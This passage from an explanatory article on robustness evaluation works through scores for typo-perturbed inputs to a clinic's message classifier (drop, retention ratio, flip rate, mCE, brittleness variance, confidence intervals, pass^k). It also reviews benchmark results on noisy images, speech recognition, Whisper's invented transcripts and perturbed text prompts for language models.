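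| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 850 | 70 | 920 |
| Wrong when clean | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A developer could compute several scores from this table, and the result looks much better on some than on others.

### Drop, ratio and flips

The simplest score is the drop from the baseline. With $A$ for accuracy, the share of cases that get the expected response:

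$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{perturbed}} = 92\% - 88\% = 4 \text{ percentage points}$

This drop is the number of extra messages in every hundred that the clinic's system misclassifies when they contain typos like these. It doesn't measure the system's original accuracy, since a classifier that falls from 54% to 50% has the same drop.

Rabanser and colleagues score agents by the share of their original performance that they keep:

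$\text{retained performance} = \min\left(\dfrac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},\ 1\right) = \min\left(\dfrac{0.88}{0.92},\ 1\right) = 0.957$

The ratio partly accounts for the baseline, because a fall from 54% to 50% gives only 0.926. But a poor system can still score well. A classifier that falls from 46% to 44% also gets 0.957, and one that is wrong half the time with or without typos gets a perfect 1. The ratio also makes losses look small when the baseline is high. The clinic's score was 0.957 even though its errors rose by half, from 80 to 120.

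With the ratio capped at 1, a system gets no extra credit for doing better on perturbed inputs, so a lucky gain on one perturbation can't offset a real loss on another. The cap also makes the average ratio over many tests slightly lower than 1 even when the perturbations make no real difference, because chance pushes scores above the baseline about as often as below it, and the cap removes only the gains.

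Neither score shows how many individual answers changed. For that, the clinic needs the flip rate, the share of messages whose correctness changed in either direction:

$\text{flip rate} = \dfrac{70 + 30}{1{,}000} = 10\%$

The drop reflects only the difference between the two kinds of flip, 70 minus 30, so it can be close to zero while many answers change. This matters at the clinic because the patients who sent the 70 messages do not benefit from the 30 improvements. However, the flip rate alone does not show whether the system got better or worse, and it does not count messages that go from one wrong label to another.

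Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, counted changes in an image classifier's predictions instead, which requires no correct answers. They made $m$ sequences of $n$ images, each image slightly different from the one before, and computed the share of neighbouring pairs on which the prediction changed:

$FP = \dfrac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$

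The term in square brackets is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. A classifier can have a low flip probability and low accuracy. If it labels the first of 31 images correctly, then switches to a wrong label at the second and keeps it, it has flipped once in 30 chances, or 3.3%, but got 30 of the 31 images wrong. For random noise, where the images have no natural order, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared the prediction for each image with the prediction for the clean original, which would expose this failure.

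### Worst cases and serious failures

Suppose the clinic also tests pasted signatures and dictation errors, and the classifier scores 91% and 79% on them. Together with the 88% on typos, the average is 86%. The worst-condition score is the lowest accuracy in any condition $j$:

$\min_j A_j = 79\%$

The 79% would matter to a patient who dictates every message. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) rewords or garbles benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and it uses two scores of this kind. One is the drop from the baseline to the worst condition, and the other is the range from the best condition to the worst. The range shows how much a score depends on choices that shouldn't matter, such as where the line breaks fall, but a system that is equally bad in every condition has a range of zero.

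The worst of many scores also tends to look bad by chance alone. If the classifier's true accuracy were 88% in each of 20 conditions, and the clinic drew a fresh 1,000 messages for each, the lowest score would average about 86%. Testing more conditions usually lowers the worst score, so worst-condition scores from test suites of different sizes are not really comparable.

The clinic can also look for the worst group of messages within one condition. Fifty of its 1,000 messages are urgent:

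| Messages | Number | Wrong when clean | Wrong with typos | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 50 | 2 | 8 | 12 points |
| All others | 950 | 78 | 112 | 3.6 points |
| All messages | 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 4 points |

Missed urgent messages rise from 2 to 8, so recall on them falls from 96% to 84%. This is probably the most important result of the test, but it barely shows in the average because the six extra misses account for only 0.6 points of the 4-point drop. The clean test would not have revealed this weakness either, because without typos the classifier did better on urgent messages than on the rest.

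The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy of any group $g$, here $\min_g A_g = 84\%$. It covers only the groups that the clinic defined. If the classifier does badly on messages from people writing in their second language, the clinic will not find out unless somebody has labeled those messages.

A severity-weighted score tries to put all failures on one scale. Give each case a weight $w_i$, which is 0 if the response is right and larger the more harm a wrong response would do, and take the average:

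$H = \dfrac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$

Rabanser and colleagues weight an agent's rule violations, such as exposing personal data, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If the clinic gives a missed urgent message a weight of 1 and any other error 0.25, $H$ rises from 0.0215 to 0.036, an increase of 67%. But these weights imply that four misfiled billing queries are as bad as one missed heart attack. If a missed urgent message counts 100 times as much as any other error, the total harm more than triples. The test results can't show which weights are right, so the clinic has to choose them with its nurses.

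Average severity per failure is a different quantity and can mislead when a developer reports it alone. Rabanser and colleagues compute it separately and combine it with how often violations occur. Suppose typos had added 40 trivial errors and no missed urgent messages. With the first set of weights, average severity per error would have fallen slightly, from 0.269 to 0.263, even though the classifier had got worse.

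### Scores relative to a reference model

Some corruptions are simply harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates mostly reflects the hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. They tested image classifiers on 15 types of corruption at five strengths each, and used AlexNet, an early neural network for images, as the reference. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

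$CE^f_c = \dfrac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. To measure what the corruption itself costs, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error first:

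$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \dfrac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$

The two forms can give opposite results. Suppose the reference model gets 40% of clean images wrong and, averaged over the five strengths, 80% of foggy ones. A newer model gets 20% and 64% wrong. Its corruption error for fog is 64/80, or 80%, so it looks better than the reference. Its relative corruption error is 44/40, or 110%, so it looks worse, because fog adds 44 points to its error rate and only 40 to the reference model's. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7%, but the relative scores suggested that robustness had declined since AlexNet.

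Someone choosing a model for foggy roads should probably use the first form, because they need to know how often the model is wrong. The relative form is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a design change has made the model more robust. But it can make a bad model look good, because a model that does equally badly on clean and corrupted images gets a relative error of zero.

The choice of reference can change which model scores better, even though the formula works with any reference and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do. Suppose model A is wrong on 20% of blurred images and 60% of foggy ones, and model B is wrong on 45% and 40%. If the reference is wrong on 50% of each, A has the better (lower) mean score, at 80% to B's 85%. If the reference is wrong on 90% of blurred images and 50% of foggy ones, B has the better score, at 65% to A's 71%.

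### Splitting the variance

The clinic's classifier gets some messages wrong because they are hard, and others because of how the patient typed them. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources. Let $Y$ be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its variance, a measure of how much it differs from case to case, splits into two parts:

$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$

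$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items (here, messages) after averaging each one over all its versions. It is large when the system always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance between versions of the same item, averaged over items. The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total:

$\Pi = \dfrac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}}$

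To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each part across the benchmarks before dividing.

The clinic has two versions of each message and so 2,000 responses, of which 1,800 are right. The total variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The variance between versions is zero for the 900 messages that the classifier got right twice or wrong twice, and 0.25 for the 100 that flipped. The average over all messages is $V_{\text{prompt}} = 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, which leaves 0.065 for $V_{\text{item}}$. The brittleness score is 0.025/0.09, or 28%.

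Because the score is a share, it can make a very good system look brittle. A classifier that gets 990 messages right in both versions and flips on the other ten flips a tenth as often as the clinic's classifier and makes far fewer errors. Its brittleness score is still 50%, because item difficulty also contributes very little variation. Similarly, when prompt sensitivity dominates the variance on a benchmark, Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that many models already know the material, not as a flaw in the benchmark.

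Run-to-run variation in the system's answers can also distort the score. Suppose there are 100 messages that the classifier labels correctly only half the time, with or without typos. If the clinic runs each version once, the classifier will label about 50 of those messages correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. The clinic would compute a $V_{\text{prompt}}$ of about 0.0125 from them, even though typos had no effect.

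In general, if $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the system gets item $i$ right in version $j$, the variance within an item is

$\text{Var}_j(p_{ij}) + \text{average}_j\left[p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})\right]$

The first term is the effect of the wording and the second is chance. With one run per version, a tester has only a single 0 or 1 from which to estimate each $p_{ij}$, so they can't separate the two terms. Because the second term is never negative, Romanou and colleagues, who ran each version once, treat their $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

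### How much a sample can show

The clinic wants to know about future messages, not just these 1,000. Since it tested the same messages twice, it can compute a paired confidence interval for the drop. With $b$ messages that became wrong, $c$ that became right and $n$ in total, the approximate 95% interval is

$\dfrac{b - c}{n} \pm 1.96 \times \dfrac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2/n}}{n}$

Here $b - c$ is 40 and $b + c$ is 100. The square root is $\sqrt{100 - 1.6} \approx 9.92$, so the margin is $1.96 \times 9.92/1{,}000$, or 1.9 points. The interval runs from about 2.1 to 5.9 points. Typos almost certainly make this classifier worse, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the measured drop.

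If the clinic had tested typos on a different 1,000 messages and got the same two scores, the interval would have been wider, from 1.4 to 6.6 points, because one set might have contained harder messages than the other. Pairing removes that source of error, and it helps most when few answers flip. If the typos had turned 40 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the drop would still be 4 points, with an interval of 2.8 to 5.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that for language models, paired comparison can let testers detect differences several times smaller.

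The sample of urgent messages is much too small. With 42 of 50 correct, the true recall with typos could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

A test with no failures at all also leaves room for doubt. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

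$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

Three hundred cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, the clinic needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. If 15 urgent messages arrive each day, collecting 3,000 would take 200 days.

The bound holds only if the cases are independent and representative of what the system will meet. They aren't representative if, say, the clinic's software only swaps letters while its patients mostly leave out words. Three thousand successes would then be little evidence of how well the system handles the patients' messages.

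Independence fails when the cases are variants of a few originals, which is very common in this kind of testing. Suppose the clinic makes its 300 cases by adding ten different sets of typos to each of 30 messages. If the classifier recognises "chest pain" in one garbled version, it will probably recognise it in the other nine. A standard correction for $m$ variants of each original is

$n_{\text{effective}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$

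where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for variants of the same original. If $\rho$ is 0, all 300 cases count. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent cases, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 5%. If it is 1, they are worth only 30, and the bound is about 10%. The clinic's pairwise suite has the same weakness. Its 1,800 cases come from 200 base messages, so a perfect score could mean a failure rate below 0.17% or merely below 1.5%, depending on how similarly the variants behave.

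When there are some failures, the clinic can calculate an interval by resampling the base messages. It draws 200 at random from its 200, with repeats allowed, includes all nine variants of each, and recomputes the score. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. With no failures, this method doesn't work, because every resample also has no failures and the interval has zero width. It is then safer to use the number of base messages, not the number of variants, in the zero-failure bound.

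### Systems whose answers vary

Large language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the clinic's classifier works this way, the clinic should first run the clean messages twice. If 60 of the 1,000 answers flip between those runs, more than half of the 100 flips in the typo test might have happened without any typos.

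Developers summarise repeated runs in several ways. If the system gets an item right with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent:

At least one of $k$ tries is right (pass@k): $1 - (1 - p)^k$

All $k$ tries are right (pass^k): $p^k$

With $p = 0.97$, pass@4 is almost exactly 100%, pass^4 is 89% and pass^16 is 61%, so such a score means little without $k$. Pass@k would be a bad choice for the clinic, because the patient sends the message once and nobody picks out the best of four labels.

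Together, the two scores show what kind of failure a system has. Two systems might both be right 97% of the time. If one always fails on the same 3% of questions, its pass^k stays at 97% however often the developer repeats them. If the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question, its pass^k falls as the number of repeats grows. The first system probably lacks some ability, while the second has the ability but does not use it consistently.

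Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around this difference on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests language models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. The lenient counterpart, family pass@4, measures whether the model can succeed at all in several attempts.

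The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and reached 100% on the lenient score, family pass@4, but they averaged only 85.8% on the strict score, family pass^4. The best models can evidently do these tasks, but not consistently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

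Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The benchmark's confidence intervals come from 10,000 rounds of resampling whole families (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), which avoids the mistake of treating variants as independent cases.

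Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from correctness. They run each of $T$ tasks $K$ times, find the share of runs $\hat{p}_t$ that succeed on task $t$, and compute

$C_{\text{out}} = \dfrac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five contributes only 0.36. The score therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a system that fails at everything would otherwise look ideal. The score also depends on the number of runs. A task that succeeds at random half the time should contribute 0, but it contributes 0.2 on average with five runs and always 1 with a single run.

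Running the same 100 messages ten times measures performance on those messages more precisely, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 messages. For each message, the clinic should average the results over the runs, separately for the clean and typo versions, and subtract the typo average from the clean average. It should then compute the interval for the drop from these 100 differences, treating each as a single observation.

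### Setting a pass mark

One way to set a threshold is to work backwards from the harm the clinic can accept. Suppose it receives 300 messages a day, of which 15 are urgent, and six of those contain many typos. If the classifier misses 16% of urgent messages with many typos, as it did in the test, the clinic will miss about one a day. If the clinic can tolerate only one a month, the classifier can miss at most one in 180, or about 0.56%. By the zero-failure bound, the classifier would have to catch every one of about 540 urgent messages with typos to show that it meets this limit. A test with 50 urgent messages is too small to show this. The clinic would have to collect more messages, accept a higher miss rate, or add a safeguard, such as having a receptionist skim the routine pile every hour.

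ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO, 2025), requires the developer to set the threshold for a performance drop or a failure rate before the assessment. The developer must take into account the task, the use case and existing good practice, and justify the threshold in the documentation. If it is too early to choose a threshold when the project starts, the developer sets one during design, taking the baseline performance into account. The draft also requires each part of the domain to be judged separately against its own threshold. If the clinic had set a maximum drop of 5 points overall and a minimum recall of 95% on urgent messages, its classifier would pass the first test and fail the second.

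Under the draft, a system counts as robust if the measured drop is below the limit. This seems too lenient for small tests. The clinic's measured drop of 4 points is within its 5-point limit, but the confidence interval extends to 5.9. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to fall below the limit. At the same drop and flip rate, the clinic would then need about 3,800 messages instead of 1,000.

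The developer should choose the measure in advance, as well as the limit. The clinic's results could be reported as "a 4-point drop", "96% of performance retained", "50% more errors" or "four times as many missed emergencies", so a developer who chooses among these afterwards can make the classifier look nearly perfect or dangerous. The developer should also decide in advance how many times to run the test. Suppose the true drop is 5.5 points, just over the 5-point limit. A test on 1,000 fresh messages would still show a drop below 5 points about 31% of the time, and a developer who retested with new messages each time would have about an 84% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

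Many developers want a single score, mainly because it makes systems easy to rank. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a robustness score by averaging the retained-performance ratios for faults, changed surroundings and reworded instructions, then average that with scores for consistency and predictability. Suppose one agent has a ratio of 0.6 for faults and 1 for the other two, and another has 0.87 on all three. Their robustness scores are practically equal, but the first agent loses 40% of its performance whenever a tool breaks. A buyer whose tools often break should avoid that agent, but couldn't tell this from the average.

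Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, and advise users to look at the individual scores that matter for their application.

The clinic could do the same and require the classifier to meet every threshold separately. But each extra threshold is another chance to fail by accident. If a system truly meets 20 thresholds but has a 5% chance of failing each one by accident, it will fail at least one about 64% of the time, assuming the results are independent. The clinic is better off setting a few thresholds for the failures that could hurt someone, and testing each one on enough cases to give a reliable result.

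## Noisy images, speech and text

Researchers have run tests like the clinic's on real image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models. Noise is the easiest kind of unexpected input to study, because a tester can add it to data that already have correct answers. In all three fields, scores on clean data did not reliably predict how well a system performed on noisy data.

### Images

To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a classifier must sort into 1,000 kinds of object. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

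- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five strengths, which gives 75 damaged versions of the image set. Where possible, the programs also vary the damage within a strength, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each image. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles types of damage it wasn't trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to disclose it if they did. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning.

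A second dataset, ImageNet-P, contains the image sequences used to calculate the flip probability. Each sequence turns one photograph into more than 30 frames, with changes so small that they should never affect the network's prediction. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it tilts or brightens slightly. The two datasets measure different things, and how well a network does on one does not determine how well it does on the other.

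The original results cover networks designed between 2012 and 2016, all trained on clean images only. The last column gives the mean corruption error, which compares each network's errors with AlexNet's:

| Network | Errors on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
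| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Most of its improvement on corrupted images came from being a better classifier in general, so the relative scores showed no gain in robustness. Results also varied widely by type of corruption. SqueezeNet was slightly better than AlexNet on clean images but made 34% more errors on JPEG-compressed ones. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed, and 89% as many when images were blurred as if seen through frosted glass.

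This finding is now out of date, because later networks, most of them larger and trained on more varied images, make far fewer errors on ImageNet-C. The corruptions have been public since 2019, so some of that progress may come from training on similar distortions.

A defence against adversarial attacks can apparently help with ordinary noise even if it fails at its main purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing made a network much more stable on ImageNet-P, although attackers had already found a way round it.

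### Speech

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

$\text{WER} = \dfrac{S + D + I}{N}$

Here S is the number of words the system replaces with other words, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Because a system can add any number of words, the rate can exceed 100%.

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested speech recognisers with 114 perturbations. They started from clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks and mixed in recorded background sounds at four levels. At the noisiest level, the speech still had ten times the power of the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels). They simulated rooms by adding echo and by combining the speech with measurements of how rooms reflect sound. They used real recordings of accented speech, dinner parties and meetings.

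Their robustness score is the rise in word error rate divided by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell, so errors on slightly degraded speech count for more. Lower is better. These are some of the English results:

| System | Clean WER | Accents | Background noise | Echo and rooms | Distant microphone at gatherings | Average robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 11.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
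| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 11.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 13.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 60.6 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

The averages also include other conditions, such as synthetic voices and special effects, but not attacks. Nvidia's Canary ranked first on a public speech recognition leaderboard at the time, and OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 ranked tenth. On robustness, Whisper ranked first and Canary fifth. More accurate systems still tended to be more robust across the whole set, so accuracy on clean audio helps somewhat to rule out poor systems, though it was much less useful for choosing between good ones.

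Larger models also tended to be more robust than smaller ones, while the amount of training data made little difference. This is slightly surprising, because many developers expect more data to improve robustness. But the comparison mixes models of different designs, so it is weak evidence about whether training the same model on more data would make it more robust.

Background noise was among the easier conditions for the three best systems, and speech at gatherings was by far the hardest. A developer who tests only with added noise could easily miss the difficulty with gatherings. The averages for English were also a poor guide to performance in other languages. On accented Spanish, Canary's word error rate rose by 205 percentage points, which is possible only if the system adds more words than the speaker said.

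More recent benchmarks focus on conditions that simulation handles badly. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) covers emotional speech, accents, background sound and people talking over each other. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes ten hours of speech in each of six English accents, among them Indian, Scottish and Singaporean. The recordings are new, so systems are less likely to have trained on them. Its results still show large gaps between standard and accented English.

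### Text that nobody spoke

When nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty, so any text the system produces is made up. The word error rate is undefined in this case because it divides by N, the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Ordinary speech benchmarks therefore miss this failure.

Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. AphasiaBank is a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can make speech slow and halting. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people. If the rates are right, around 50 transcripts were harmful. *Reducing Hallucinated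 Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity.

Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced. This helps it transcribe unclear speech, but probably also lets it keep producing fluent text when there is no speech.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), by Barański and colleagues, tested Whisper on recordings without speech, varying the type and length of the sound. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. Typical inventions were repeated acknowledgements, phrases from subtitles and markers for applause.

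*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for the same model on a different set of sounds. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 86.9% of the recordings, and Whisper small for 72.6%. The larger model did worse here, although larger versions of Whisper are better at transcribing noisy speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted large-v3's internal activity while it ran, which cut its rate to 27.3% but slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

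The difference between 40.3% and 86.9% means no single figure describes how often Whisper invents text. A developer would have to measure the rate on the sounds that its users' microphones pick up.

Other speech recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also chose the test files. Whisper's errors may spread to other systems. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from transcripts that Whisper wrote.

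This matters for the clinic because some of its patients dictate their messages, and those who are short of breath will pause often. An invented sentence is usually fluent and correctly spelled, so both the classifier and a nurse could easily miss it. The clinic should test the dictation software with silence, breathing and a television in the next room, none of which should produce any text.

### Text

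Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues published in October 2026, is an unusually broad test of how untidy or altered wording affects language models. Its edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits: typos, missing small words such as "of", split or merged words, and extra spaces
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
- Additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording
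- Paraphrases: rewordings by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both

Romanou and colleagues applied the edits to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are HumanEval, in which models write short programs, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

An edit counted as preserving the meaning if the question kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. For the four riskiest word-level edits, GPT-5 checked 2,400 multiple-choice questions and rejected only five. On a smaller sample, its judgments matched those of three experts 94% of the time. Tran's check of word-level edits found far more changes of meaning, but it used the stricter test of whether two texts meant the same thing. A badly garbled question may still have only one sensible answer among its four options.

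The table shows the loss, in percentage points, from the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
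| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, whatever its size. The effect of padding varied much more. The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, is for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the table, when the questions were put in quotation marks. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them into more standard language. If so, the test understates the effect of human rewording.

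These figures have several limitations. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably held it back, since its clean score was lower than that of Qwen3 32B. The version tested dates from August 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The typo test was severe because each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled, a rate few people reach even on a phone. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for the loss from word-level edits is 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude, so the table does not show which of the two copes better.

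The programming results need even more caution. Word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their programs, for example by writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number". A HumanEval question includes the opening lines of a program, so splitting a word there can put an error in the code itself. It is debatable whether a model should copy that error or repair it. The meaning check covered only the multiple-choice questions.

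On GSM8K, the same edits affected the two models differently. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost less than five points. Additions to the prompt raised Llama's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. An edit that should be irrelevant can evidently help as well as harm, which suggests that the clean score depended partly on how the benchmark happened to word its prompts.

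#### Changes in ranking

A single type of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) in 63% of cases. For example, putting quotation marks around the questions lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0% and the smaller Qwen3 4B's from 75.7% to 68.5%. A buyer who compared the two models' scores on the original questions would have chosen the one that did worse when the quotation marks were added.

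The 63% figure counts every change of order, including swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it overstates the disruption. Rank correlations are more informative. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the clean ranking was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. Most edits left the ranking broadly intact, and padding with line breaks disturbed it most.

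#### Whether reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning, which might let a model notice and correct typos, helps Claude Opus 4.5 handle three damaging word-level edits. Reasoning raised accuracy overall, but the edits still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning. GPT-5 rated the reasoning itself slightly worse when the edits were present.

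In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, on MMLU questions without limiting how long it could reason. Its accuracy still fell from 91.3% to 86.5% when 5% of the words contained typos, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected them. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. Reasoning may therefore help somewhat, but comparing two different models does not isolate its effect.

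#### How much typos cost

Suresh and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with other results. They found that Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 16 points on MMLU when only 5% of words had typos. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested the same model and 11 others on MMLU, with typos in 10%, 30% and 50% of words. The worst-affected model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, lost 10.6%.

GPT-4o mini's results in the study by Suresh and colleagues are also odd. Its score fell 7 points when typos went from 0% to 5% of words, but only 6 more between 5% and 75%. Perhaps one typo in the wrong place causes most of the drop, or perhaps the clean and altered prompts differed in something besides the typos. Running the clean questions through the same software with the typo rate set to zero would test the second explanation.

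Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance to typos, doubled letters or missing letters. Phi-4, the largest model they tested at 14 billion parameters, had the biggest drop in score on a benchmark of reasoning about stories, almost 10%. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest, scored higher on MMLU-Pro when the questions contained typos than when they didn't. They suspect that the noise lowered the two Phi models' scores because their training relied heavily on synthetic text, which contains few errors. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

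Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, studied a task much closer to the clinic's. They tested 41 models of at most 9 billion parameters on 500 requests to a voice assistant. For each request, the models had to choose among 60 intentions, such as setting an alarm. They analysed the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right.

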